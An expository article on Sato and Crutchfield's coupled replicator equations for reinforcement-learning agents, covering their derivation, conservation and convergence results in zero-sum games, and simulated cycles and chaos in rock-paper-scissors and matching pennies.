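# James Crutchfield and Yuzuru Sato on coupled replicator equations for learning agents

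## The question, the learning rule and the basic terms

The coupled replicator equations are differential equations for a group of agents that learn from rewards while adapting to one another. An agent is anything that chooses repeatedly among a few actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. Its choice distribution is the set of probabilities with which it picks those actions. The equations give the rate at which each agent's choice distribution changes, given what the others are doing. In 2003, Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield published their derivation of the equations from a simple rule of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner repeats what has earned it rewards.

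Crutchfield and Sato wanted to know how a group behaves when each agent only reinforces actions that have been rewarded, and its surroundings consist of other agents doing the same. A single agent that never forgets a reward, in fixed surroundings, ends up taking the most rewarding action every time. With a second learner, the reward for each action depends on what that learner currently does, which in turn depends on what the first has been doing. By the time the first agent has learned the best action, another may be better. In their survey *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) describe each agent as chasing a moving target, and point out that proofs of convergence for a single learner no longer apply.

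Most of the work appears in three papers. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two players of rock-paper-scissors who remember every reward in full. They took their equations from earlier literature and mentioned unpublished work by Sato and Crutchfield on games with more players. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) supplied the theory behind that model and added memory loss. Their paper first circulated as a Santa Fe Institute working paper, and *Physical Review E* published it in January 2003. In the 37-page *Stability and diversity in collective adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield (2005) extended the equations to any number of agents and worked through more games.

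Sato was at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, when the first paper appeared. He moved to the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in 2002 and to Hokkaido University in 2006, according to his profile page there, *Yuzuru Sato*. Crutchfield was at Santa Fe throughout these years and later at the University of California, Davis. J. Doyne Farmer, the third author of the 2002 paper, was also at Santa Fe. Eizo Akiyama worked at the University of Tsukuba.

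### The learning rule

An agent keeps one number for each of its actions, a memory of how well that action has paid. Write Qᵢ for the memory of action i. All the memories start at zero. At each step the agent takes one action, receives a reward r and updates every memory:

- for the action it has just taken, new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + r
- for every other action, new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ

The constant α (alpha) is the memory loss rate, which can be zero or any number below 1. At α = 0.1, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 one step later and for about 0.35 after ten steps, so recent rewards outweigh old ones. At α = 0 the agent has perfect memory, and Qᵢ is simply the sum of everything action i has ever earned. The difference matters more than it may seem. Under perfect memory the gap between two actions can grow without limit. With α = 0.1 and rewards no larger than 1, no memory can climb above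 10, because at that level each step's forgetting cancels the largest possible gain. (Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield also divide each change by a constant T, the number of interactions that fit between two adjustments of behavior. The rule above has T = 1.)

The memories then fix the choice distribution. Agent X picks action i with probability

xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / [exp(βQ₁) + exp(βQ₂) + … + exp(βQ_N)]

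where N is the number of actions and β (beta) is the adaptation rate, which sets how strongly remembered rewards shape the agent's choices. Agent Y follows the same rule with its own memories and its own α and β, and its probabilities are y₁, y₂ and so on.

Suppose an agent with three actions has the memories Q = (1, 0, 0). At β = 1 the exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. At β = 3 the same memories give about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. Only the differences between memories matter, so Q = (6, 5, 5) gives the same probabilities as Q = (1, 0, 0). At β = 0 the agent ignores its memories and picks each action with equal probability. As β grows toward infinity, the probability that it picks the action with the largest memory approaches 1.

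Machine learning researchers call this formula softmax or Boltzmann exploration, and usually write it with a "temperature" equal to 1/β. An action with a poor record still has some chance of being chosen. This is useful because the record may be out of date, but it also means that the agent sometimes takes an action that is probably inferior. In the 2003 paper, α is the "memory decay rate" and β is the "learning sensitivity". Later authors often call β the intensity of choice.

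### What the agents do not know

An agent updates its memories using only the action it took and the reward it received. It never sees the payoff table or the other agents' choices. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield point out that the agents do not know whether they are playing a game, how many other agents there are, or even whether any others exist. An agent learning rock-paper-scissors this way is like someone playing three slot machines whose payouts keep drifting for no visible reason.

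Classical game theory assumes nearly the opposite, that players know the whole structure of the game and how the others make decisions, and studies what rational players would do with that knowledge. In Sato and Crutchfield's model, the agents generate the game without representing it, and it appears only in an outside observer's description of the group.

Bloembergen and colleagues call these agents independent learners. Joint-action learners, by contrast, watch what the others do, estimate their choice distributions and respond to the estimates. They can coordinate better, but they must be able to see the others' actions, and the complexity of their method grows exponentially with the number of agents. For independent learners, complexity grows only in proportion to that number. Independent learners have no explicit means of coordinating, but they have done well in many settings with several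 agents. The model severely limits what its agents know, but the same limits ordinarily apply to any single-agent algorithm used among other learners.

### Games and equilibria

A payoff matrix lists an agent's reward for every combination of its own action and the other agent's. This is the one for agent X in the version of rock-paper-scissors that runs through all three papers:

| X's action | Y plays rock | Y plays scissors | Y plays paper |
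|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ε_X | 1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | ε_X | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −1 | ε_X |

Agent Y has the same matrix with ε_Y in place of ε_X. These two values, which lie between −1 and 1, are the tie rewards, the rewards each agent gets when both choose the same action. Both are zero in the children's game. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer give an example where they can be nonzero, in which two broadcasters compete for one time slot and the audience prefers sports to news, news to drama, and drama to sports. If both show the same kind of program, the broadcaster with the better reputation wins the larger audience, so a tie is good for one and bad for the other.

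If the audience has a fixed size, one broadcaster's gain is the other's loss. A game is zero-sum when the agents' rewards always add up to zero. Wins and losses in the matrix cancel, so the two-agent game is zero-sum exactly when ε_X + ε_Y = 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choice distributions, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, because every action loses to some other action. The only equilibrium is for both agents to play each action with probability 1/3. Against an opponent who plays this way, each of X's actions earns ε_X/3 on average, so X gains nothing by changing. The equilibrium is the same whatever the tie rewards are.

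An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Bloembergen and colleagues use, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. This makes mutual defection the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

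Game theorists often predict that people will play an equilibrium. This is a natural prediction if the players know everything and reason perfectly, but it needs an argument when they have to learn. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer noted that many economists saw no compelling account of how learners would reach an equilibrium. Equations for the learning process let researchers check whether they reach one in each game.

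### The replicator equation and earlier work

The ordinary replicator equation comes from biology. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, modeled a population whose members play a game against one another, with success in the game leading to more offspring. If xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, then

growth rate of xᵢ = (payoff of strategy i) − (average payoff in the population)

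where the growth rate is relative to the present share. A strategy spreads when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. Take a population with 50 percent rock players, 30 percent scissors and 20 percent paper, and no reward for ties. Rock beats the 30 percent and loses to the 20, for an average payoff of 0.1. Paper earns 0.2 and scissors −0.3. The population average is zero, so at that moment paper is growing at a rate of 20 percent per unit of time and rock at 10 percent, while scissors shrinks at 30 percent. Rock is the commonest strategy, and the strategy that beats it is spreading fastest.

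Taylor (1979), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies with Two Types of Player*, gave the replicator equation for two populations, such as males and females or two competing species, in which the success of a strategy depends on the mix in both. The same form can describe two learning agents if each population's shares are replaced by one agent's probabilities. That substitution is only an analogy until someone shows that learning changes probabilities the way reproduction changes shares. Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed this for an older psychological model of learning, in which a rewarded action becomes more probable and the others less so. As the learning steps become very small, the model converges to the replicator equation.

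Unlike that learner, Sato and Crutchfield's has a memory that decays. The decay adds a term that pulls each choice distribution back toward equal probabilities. With perfect memory and equal adaptation rates, this term drops out, leaving Taylor's two-population equations.

A very similar derivation appeared in the same year. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, combined Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts a stored value for the action just taken, with the softmax choice rule. Their equations also combine the replicator equation, which they interpret as exploitation of what the agent has learned, with a randomizing term, which they interpret as exploration. Both terms are the same as Sato and Crutchfield's apart from the names of the constants, so "forgetting" and "exploring" are two interpretations of the same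 randomizing term. Other researchers soon named the equations after Sato and Crutchfield, as in *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games*. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) still cites both 2003 papers.

### Words for motion

With three actions, a choice distribution is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for always playing one action, and the center stands for equal probabilities. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, two numbers are enough to locate the point. A pair of agents is therefore described by four numbers, and the path this state follows as the agents learn is called its trajectory.

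At a fixed point, the state does not change. In rock-paper-scissors, the center is a fixed point because every action earns the same reward there, so neither agent has anything to learn. A fixed point is stable if nearby trajectories stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield give a simple case with a single agent and constant rewards of about 0.33, −1.17 and 0.83 for its three actions. With perfect memory, the agent moves to a corner, where it always takes the third action. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, it settles inside the triangle at probabilities that work out to roughly 0.36, 0.22 and 0.42, because forgetting leaves it with only a mild preference for the best action.

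A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach, so the behavior ends up repeating with a fixed period. Quasiperiodic motion combines rhythms whose periods have no common multiple, so it is regular but never repeats exactly.

Chaos is harder to recognize by eye and is defined using the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two trajectories grows or shrinks. If the exponent is 0.05, the difference grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 units of time. An error of one part in a million then grows a millionfold in about 280 units, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 140 units. Motion is chaotic if it is deterministic, stays within bounds and has a positive Lyapunov exponent. Long forecasts of such motion fail even though it involves no randomness. Sato and his coauthors found chaos in rock-paper-scissors.

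A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has dimensions, four for the two-agent game, and their sum shows whether the dynamics are conservative or dissipative. Conservative dynamics may stretch and fold a small cloud of starting points as each point follows its own trajectory, but they keep the cloud's volume constant (in suitable coordinates), and the exponents add up to zero. Dissipative dynamics shrink the volume, and the sum is negative. A conservative system has no attractor, meaning no state or set of states that draws in the trajectories around it, so agents that start away from the equilibrium cannot all converge to it. In Sato and Crutchfield's equations, perfect memory (a memory loss rate of zero) makes the dynamics conservative, and any forgetting makes them dissipative.

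## Mathematical results: from the learning rule to the equations

The learning rule proceeds in discrete steps and involves chance, because each agent draws its actions at random, while the coupled replicator equations are smooth and deterministic. To derive the equations from the rule, Sato and Crutchfield assume that the agents interact many times before their choice distributions change noticeably. During that time X faces an almost constant mixture of Y's actions, so random variation in the rewards averages out and only the average rewards affect how X's choice distribution changes.

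Let aᵢⱼ be X's reward when X takes action i and Y takes action j, the entry in row i and column j of X's payoff matrix A. If Y picks its actions with probabilities y₁, y₂ and so on, action i earns X an average of

Rᵢ = aᵢ₁y₁ + aᵢ₂y₂ + … = (Ay)ᵢ

where (Ay)ᵢ is the usual shorthand for the sum. Y's average rewards follow in the same way from its own matrix B and X's choice distribution. This assumes that the two agents draw their actions independently at each moment, and that the payoffs change far more slowly than the agents learn. The memories then obey

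rate of change of Qᵢ = Rᵢ − αQᵢ

Reward fills each memory, and forgetting drains it in proportion to what it holds.

The softmax formula makes log xᵢ equal to βQᵢ minus an amount that is the same for every action. The relative growth rate of xᵢ is therefore β times the rate of change of Qᵢ, minus the average of that quantity over all the agent's actions. Since βQᵢ and log xᵢ differ only by a shared amount, log xᵢ can replace βQᵢ in the forgetting term, and the memories drop out:

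(rate of change of xᵢ) / xᵢ = β(Rᵢ − R) + α(Hᵢ − H)

Here Hᵢ = −log xᵢ, where log is the natural logarithm, and R and H are the averages of Rᵢ and Hᵢ over X's current choices. This equation and the matching one for Y make up the whole model, so the two choice distributions alone determine how both change.

The reward term, β(Rᵢ − R), is the ordinary replicator equation, which concentrates choice on actions with above-average rewards. In the forgetting term, Hᵢ is larger for rare actions (4.6 at a probability of 0.01, against 0.7 at 0.5), so the term flattens the distribution by raising rare actions and lowering common ones. Suppose X plays rock, scissors and paper with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 against a Y that plays them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ties score 0, β is 1 and α is 0.1. Rock's reward is slightly above X's average, so its reward term is +0.06, but its forgetting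 term is −0.044 because X already plays rock often. Both terms are positive for paper, which grows at a relative rate of about 0.23.

### One agent with fixed rewards

With a single agent and constant rewards, each memory rises or falls until forgetting balances reward, at Qᵢ = Rᵢ/α. The choice probabilities xᵢ then settle in proportion to exp(βRᵢ/α). For the forgetful agent that Sato and colleagues simulated, with rewards of 1/3, −7/6 and 5/6, β = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the memories settle at about 1.11, −3.89 and 2.78, which explains why the choice probabilities settle at (0.36, 0.22, 0.42).

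With perfect memory, the same agent's memories don't decay, so it ends up always taking the third action. The gap between its memory for the third action and its memory for the first grows by 0.5 per unit of time, so the odds in favor of the third action over the first grow by a factor of exp(0.05) per unit. If the odds start even, they are about 148 to 1 after 100 units.

### A missing factor in the averaging step

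The averaging step in the derivation has a gap. Under the 2005 rule, a reward enters memory i only when the agent takes action i. If X plays rock 10 percent of the time and earns 0.5 on average each time, then in 1,000 interactions it plays rock about 100 times and collects about 50 from it, or 0.05 per interaction. The average inflow into memory i is therefore xᵢRᵢ, but the equations use Rᵢ.

Sato and colleagues work out this limit in an appendix. They average a sum in which a marker equals 1 when the agents choose a given pair of actions and 0 otherwise. If the agents choose independently, X's action i and Y's action m coincide a fraction xᵢyₘ of the time, but the printed limit contains only yₘ. The preprint attaches a condition to an intermediate formula, "when action i is chosen by X at step t". This condition may explain the missing xᵢ, because among the steps on which X chooses i, Y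 chooses m a fraction yₘ of the time. The published version omits the condition but has the same limit.

With the factor included, the forgetful agent in the example above would settle at about (0.34, 0.29, 0.36), noticeably closer to equal probabilities. An agent with perfect memory might then fail to find the best action. If it already played the first action more than 2.5 times as often as the third, the first would accumulate reward faster because the agent used it more, and the agent would end up always taking it. Adding the same constant to every reward would also change the outcome, whereas the constant cancels in the printed equations.

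Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, find the same gap in the equations that Tuyls and colleagues derived for Q-learning. The derivation tacitly assumes that an agent updates the value of every action at every step, although the algorithm updates only the value of the chosen action. In Q-learning, forgetting also acts only on the chosen action, so the factor multiplies both reward and forgetting. It therefore does not move the resting points, though it can make them unstable. In Sato and Crutchfield's rule, every memory decays at every step, so the resting points can move.

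The equations describe some learners exactly or nearly exactly. One is an agent that finds out after each step what every action would have earned. The rule in the 2003 paper doesn't mark which action was chosen, so taken literally it describes this agent. The agent still doesn't need to know that it is in a game, but it sees more than the rewards it receives, which weakens the claim about how little the agents know.

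An agent can also compensate for taking some actions rarely by dividing each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. Kaisers and Tuyls did this for Q-learning in 2010, following earlier work by Leslie and Collins, and named the result frequency-adjusted Q-learning. The correction is noisy for rare actions, since the reward for an action taken 1 percent of the time is multiplied by 100. Kaisers and Tuyls therefore capped the size of the learning steps.

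Finally, an agent can keep its choice distribution fixed for a batch of interactions and average each action's rewards over the times it took that action. Goll and colleagues cite earlier work by Barfuss in which the equations matched such learners well for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 interactions, but not for smaller ones. Sato and Crutchfield's agents also interact many times between adjustments, but their rule divides by the total number of interactions, so the factor xᵢ remains however large the batch is. The results below are theorems about the equations, so they apply to learners of these kinds but not automatically to the agent that the 2005 paper describes.

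### Log-ratios and shrinking volumes

The equations become simpler if one follows the ratios between probabilities. For three actions, Sato and Crutchfield use u₁ = log(x₂/x₁) and u₂ = log(x₃/x₁), with v₁ and v₂ defined in the same way for Y. Subtracting the equation for x₁ from the equation for another action removes both averages, and leaves

rate of change of uᵢ = β(Rᵢ₊₁ − R₁) − αuᵢ

Forgetting is now exponential decay. If α = 0.01 and all actions pay the same, every log-ratio halves in about 69 units of time. An agent that initially prefers one action to another by 10 to 1 will prefer it by about 3.2 to 1 after 69 units and by about 1.8 to 1 after 138.

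This form also shows what happens to a small cloud of starting points. Its volume grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the sum, over all coordinates, of how strongly each coordinate's velocity depends on that coordinate itself. The rewards in X's equations depend only on what Y does, so they contribute nothing. Each of X's N − 1 log-ratios contributes −α_X and each of Y's contributes −α_Y. Volumes therefore shrink at the rate

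(N − 1)(α_X + α_Y)

whatever the game. With three actions and α = 0.01 for both agents, the rate is 0.04, and the volume halves about every 17 units. (The 2005 paper has N in place of N − 1, because it uses one redundant coordinate per agent. The Lyapunov exponents it reports for a three-agent game add up to −0.060, which agrees with N − 1.) With perfect memory the rate is zero and the dynamics are conservative. The missing factor would spoil this result, since X's inflow of reward would then depend on X's own probabilities.

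Play may not settle down even if the volume shrinks, because a cloud of states can collapse onto a closed loop or a chaotic set as well as onto a point. The rate above is the same in all three cases. Proving convergence requires a quantity that decreases along every trajectory.

### Zero-sum games with perfect memory

In zero-sum games there is such a candidate, and with perfect memory it turns out not to change at all. Suppose the game has an interior equilibrium (x*, y*), one in which both agents use every action with positive probability. The relative entropy from x* to x is

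D(x*‖x) = Σ x*ᵢ log(x*ᵢ/xᵢ)

where Σ means a sum over the actions. It is zero when x equals x*, positive otherwise, and grows without limit as any xᵢ approaches zero. Distance E adds up the two agents' relative entropies, each divided by that agent's adaptation rate:

E = D(x*‖x)/β_X + D(y*‖y)/β_Y

Sato and colleagues prove that E is constant by differentiating it. X's part of E grows at the rate (x − x*)·Ay, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This rate is how much more X currently earns than it would by playing x* against the same opponent. All of X's actions earn the same against y*, so (x − x*)·Ay* is zero, and subtracting it gives (x − x*)·A(y − y*). Y's part grows at the rate (y − y*)·B(x − x*). In a zero-sum game, these two rates sum to zero.

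So one agent can approach the equilibrium only if the other moves away from it. For example, if X starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Y at equal probabilities in rock-paper-scissors with β = 1, E is about 0.070, all of it from X. If X reaches equal probabilities, Y must then be 0.070 away. Unless both agents start at the equilibrium, they never reach it together or converge to it.

Their time averages do converge to an equilibrium. Over a long period, the average growth rate of log xᵢ is its total change divided by the length of the period, which tends to zero as long as xᵢ stays away from zero. This rate also equals β times the difference between action i's payoff against Y's average play and X's overall average payoff. All of X's actions must therefore earn the same against Y's average play, and the same holds with the agents exchanged. These conditions define an interior equilibrium. In a zero-sum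 game, every probability stays away from zero because E is constant. In other games with perfect memory, trajectories may approach the boundary, and the argument then fails. Even where it holds, the average can describe the agents poorly, since a player who drifts from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors may average a third of each and still be easy to beat at any given moment.

Physicists call a system Hamiltonian if a single conserved function, usually the energy, generates its motion. In a frictionless pendulum, how energy depends on speed determines how position changes, and how it depends on position determines how speed changes. Here E corresponds to the energy. If both agents have the same number of actions, how E varies with Y's log-ratios determines how X's change, and vice versa. Hofbauer had already noted this structure in replicator equations in 1996. A Hamiltonian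 system can be regular or chaotic, and both behaviors occur in simulations of rock-paper-scissors.

Sato and colleagues add an interpretation in terms of information. Hᵢ measures how surprising action i is, H is the average surprise (the entropy of the choice distribution), and relative entropy is the extra surprise of an observer who expects x when the choices follow x*. A single agent in a fixed environment takes in information from it, and the agent's relative entropy from the distribution the environment favors falls steadily. With two learners, information flows in both directions and E need not fall. In the preprint, Sato and colleagues called the two terms of the log-ratio equations information "influx" and "dissipation"; in the published description, they refer to changes in uncertainty. This vocabulary adds no predictions to those of the equations, but it explains why relative entropy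 is the natural distance to use.

E is conserved only if the agents are in conflict. If both agents always receive the same reward, learning with perfect memory can only raise their average reward. Sato and colleagues conclude that play then reaches one of the stable states, provided no payoffs are tied.

### Zero-sum games in which both agents forget

Forgetting changes the outcome completely, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let (p, q) be a resting point of the equations with both memory loss rates positive. For X to stand still there, β_X(Aq)ᵢ − α_X log pᵢ must have the same value for every action, and the matching condition must hold for Y. Measure E from (p, q) instead of from the Nash equilibrium, and write dE/dt for its rate of change. The earlier calculation then gives

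dE/dt = (x − p)·A(y − q) + (y − q)·B(x − p) − (α_X/β_X)S_X − (α_Y/β_Y)S_Y

where S_X = Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)(log xᵢ − log pᵢ), and S_Y is the same sum for Y. In a zero-sum game the two products with A and B cancel, as before. In S_X the two brackets always have the same sign, so S_X is positive unless x = p. E therefore falls everywhere except at (p, q), and play converges to that point from any start in which every action has some probability.

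Because S_X equals D(p‖x) + D(x‖p), the proof also shows that E shrinks at a relative rate no smaller than the smaller of the two memory loss rates. At α = 0.01, E halves in at most about 69 time units. Only one resting point can have all probabilities positive. If there were two, E measured from one would have to be falling at the other, but nothing changes at a resting point.

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove this more generally, for networks in which any number of agents play zero-sum games with their neighbors. They also allow weighted zero-sum games, in which the rewards sum to zero after each agent's rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. Their learners update the value of every action, so the missing factor does not arise. Their printed equations omit the constants that set each agent's learning speed,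 but dividing each relative entropy by β, as E does, accounts for unequal speeds.

Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) reaches a similar result from a different learning rule. Its agents track regret, how much better each action would have done than their actual play, and feed it into a softmax. As the agents within each large population become alike, their behavior comes closer to following the same equations, and in weighted zero-sum games it converges to a single point.

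That point is usually not a Nash equilibrium. Economists call it a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent favors the actions that pay better against the other's play but doesn't always choose the best one. In rock-paper-scissors the two equilibria coincide at the center. In other games, a smaller α brings the resting point closer to Nash play, but it also lowers the guaranteed speed of convergence, which falls to zero when memory is perfect. The proof assumes that both agents forget. When Leonardos and colleagues simulated two-agent matching pennies, play still converged with only one agent exploring, but cycled around the equilibrium with neither exploring.

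The proof also needs the rewards to cancel. In rock-paper-scissors with arbitrary tie rewards, the two products in dE/dt add up to

(ε_X + ε_Y) × Σ (xᵢ − 1/3)(yᵢ − 1/3)

A positive ε_X + ε_Y pushes E up when the agents lean toward the same actions and down when they lean toward different ones. If the sum is small enough, E still falls everywhere. When both agents have α = 0.01 and β = 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on relative entropy, guarantees this for |ε_X + ε_Y| < 0.02. With larger sums, E can rise, so the proof no longer applies, and simulations show limit cycles and chaos even though both agents forget.

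## Simulations of small games: cycles and chaos

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. X wins if the coins differ, and Y wins if they match. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. In 2005, Sato and colleagues simulated the game with stakes of 0.5 for X and 0.3 for Y, and with equal adaptation rates. Under perfect memory, play circled the equilibrium in closed loops. If Y favors heads, X learns to show tails, so Y moves to tails, X moves to heads, and Y returns to heads. With both adaptation rates set to 1, the equations give a period of about 16 time units for a small loop.

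With these unequal stakes, the game is a weighted zero-sum game (weights of 3 for X and 5 for Y), so the proof of convergence for forgetful agents still applies. With memory loss rates of 0.02 for X and 0.01 for Y, play spiraled into the equilibrium. Near the center, the spiral halves in size about every 46 time units, or roughly every three circuits.

In matching pennies, two numbers describe the state and one conserved quantity confines it to a curve, so play can't do anything more complicated than move along that curve. The state in rock-paper-scissors has four numbers, so even when the distance E is constant, play can move over a three-dimensional surface.

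### Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors with perfect memory

When both tie rewards, ε_X and ε_Y, are zero, the simulated motion is quasiperiodic. Each trajectory winds around a doughnut-shaped surface, and for some starting points this surface is tied in a trefoil knot.

Chaos appears when ties favor one agent at the other's expense. In 2002, Sato and colleagues looked for it by plotting a dot each time a trajectory crossed a chosen surface. Regular motion leaves dots along closed curves, while chaotic motion scatters them. The researchers followed trajectories from 25 starting points, in which X's probability of playing one action ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. As they raised X's payoff for a tie, ε_X, from 0 to 0.5, with Y's payoff set to ε_Y = −ε_X, some of the curves broke up into scattered dots.

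They also published Lyapunov exponents for the five starting points nearest the edge of X's triangle. At ε_X = 0.5, the largest exponents were 0.0616, 0.0350, 0.0281, 0.0121 and 0.0002, so the first four trajectories were chaotic and the fifth was regular. At ε_X = 0.25, only the first three were chaotic. With no tie rewards, the true exponents should be zero, but the calculated values reached 0.0014, which is a rough measure of the numerical error.

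In 2005, Sato and colleagues compared six starting points with the same value of E, about 0.744. At ε_X = 0.5 and ε_Y = −0.5, they found:

| X's initial probability of rock | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0364 | Chaotic |
| 0.06 | 0.0415 | Chaotic |
| 0.07 | 0.0005 | Regular |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | Chaotic |
| 0.09 | 0.0006 | Regular |
| 0.10 | 0.0005 | Regular |

Regular and chaotic trajectories lie so close together that one cannot tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce. At an exponent of 0.0415, a difference of one part in a million grows to order one in about 330 time units. A small circuit around the equilibrium takes about 10 units, so a forecast that starts with that error would fail after some 30 circuits.

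Olszowiec (2016), in *Complex behaviour in cyclic competition bimatrix games*, did not reproduce these numbers. He used a different numerical method and found no starting point at ε_X = 0.5 with a largest exponent of order 0.01. His estimates were mostly of that order between times 200 and 400, but by time 2,000 they had fallen to about 0.0001, which is no larger than the values Sato and colleagues obtained for regular motion.

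The choice of starting points may explain part of the gap. Olszowiec's listed starting points for other tie rewards are extremely close to the edge, with log-ratios as large as 99. A log-ratio in this game changes by at most 2 per time unit, so returning from 99 to zero takes at least about 50 units, and the dynamics are slower overall, including the growth of errors. Olszowiec also inferred from slightly negative sums of exponents that the equations are dissipative under perfect memory. In log-ratio coordinates the sum must be exactly zero, so the negative values are numerical error. He did not dispute that the zero-sum game is chaotic, but the size of the exponents is less certain than the published decimals suggest. Running his method from the 2002 and 2005 starting points would settle the question of their size.

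### Tie rewards that do not cancel

If the tie rewards don't add up to zero, E is no longer constant, even under perfect memory. Without forgetting, its rate of change simplifies to

dE/dt = (ε_X + ε_Y) × (x·y − 1/3)

where x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ is the chance of a tie. Wins and losses cancel, so the agents' combined reward is (ε_X + ε_Y) times that chance, which is 1/3 at the equilibrium. E therefore rises at exactly the rate at which the agents together earn more than they would at the equilibrium.

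When the sum is negative, the agents do better by avoiding ties, and E rises as they do. Sato and colleagues ran this case with ε_X = −0.1 and ε_Y = 0.05. Play moved toward the edges, where each agent almost always takes one action, and settled into an orderly cycle in which the agents take turns winning. If X is playing rock and Y paper, X is losing and switches to scissors. Now Y is losing and switches to rock, so X switches to paper, and so on.

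Garrido-da-Silva and Castro (2016), in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game*, proved that this alternating cycle attracts almost all nearby starting points when the tie rewards add up to less than zero, and essentially none when they add up to more than zero.

Each stay near a pair of actions lasts longer than the one before, because the unused actions become rarer and take longer to recover. Sato and colleagues wrote in 2002 that the stays grow linearly with time, and in 2005 that they grow more slowly than exponentially from one visit to the next. For the tie rewards Sato and colleagues used, Garrido-da-Silva and Castro's formulas imply growth of about 6 percent per full cycle of six switches. This growth is exponential in the number of cycles, but slow enough to look linear in a short run.

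With the signs reversed (ε_X = 0.1 and ε_Y = −0.05), the stays still lengthened on average, but the order of actions became irregular. An agent losing with rock against paper can improve by moving to scissors and winning or by moving to paper and tying. Both actions become more probable, and which one takes over first depends on the tiny probabilities left by earlier play. The orderly cycle doesn't hold because ties are rare along it, so by the formula for dE/dt, E now falls there and play moves back from the edge.

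Sato and colleagues called this behavior a chaotic transient that never ends. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro found that none of the five simple cycles they studied is stable at these tie rewards, which is consistent with that description but doesn't prove chaos. Aguiar and Castro had claimed in 2010 to prove the stronger result that play near the edges can follow every possible sequence of switches. Olszowiec found a mistake in how they matched the motion near one corner to the motion near the next, and correcting it rules out some sequences close to the edges. For example, play there cannot go from a tie to a win for one agent, then to a win for the other, and then to another tie.

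When the sum of the tie rewards is positive and larger, play can become regular again. Olszowiec started trajectories very near the equilibrium and found that, for tie rewards such as 0.9 and 0.4, almost all of them quickly approached a different cycle. In this cycle, the agent with the higher tie reward copies its opponent's action and gets a tie, the opponent switches to the action that beats it, and the first agent copies again. The first agent never wins, but its reward for a tie is nearly as large as its reward for a win. A positive sum is therefore not enough to produce chaos in the perfect-memory game, although Sato and colleagues had described the game as chaotic for all positive sums.

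### Agents that forget

Memory loss pulls play back from the edges, so the time spent near each single action no longer grows without limit. In 2003, Sato and Crutchfield set both memory loss rates to 0.01 and ε_X to 0.5, and varied ε_Y from −1 to 1. Play settled into a limit cycle at ε_Y = 0.025 and was chaotic at ε_Y = −0.365. The agents could reach the equilibrium when the game was nearly zero-sum. A linear approximation of the equations near the equilibrium shows that it is locally stable if the tie rewards add up to between about −0.06 and 0.06. This range is three times as wide as the one in which the argument based on E guarantees convergence from every starting point.

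The 2005 simulations varied how fast one agent forgets. Sato and colleagues fixed ε_X = 0.5, ε_Y = −0.3 and α_Y = 0.01, and lowered α_X:

- above about 0.055, the equilibrium is stable
- at 0.025 and 0.021, play follows a limit cycle
- at 0.0198, play is chaotic

The formula that Sato and colleagues give for the equilibrium's stability implies that the change at 0.055 is a Hopf bifurcation, where small oscillations around the equilibrium stop dying out and begin to grow. Here they have a period of about 11 time units. The paper describes this change as period doubling, in which a cycle begins to close after two loops instead of one, but an equilibrium has no period to double. Period doubling comes later, as α_X falls further and the limit cycle gives way to chaos.

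Below the threshold of 0.055, slower forgetting makes play less orderly. At α_X = 0.025, the entropy of each agent's choice distribution oscillates between log 2 and log 3, the values for an even choice between two actions and among three. At α_X = 0.01, it varies irregularly between zero and log 3, so an agent sometimes plays a single action almost all the time and sometimes mixes all three evenly. That simulation took about 100 million time units, or millions of circuits, to reach its long-run behavior. Any real pair of learners with these settings would never get past the transient, so the way the agents approach the attractor matters more here than the attractor itself.

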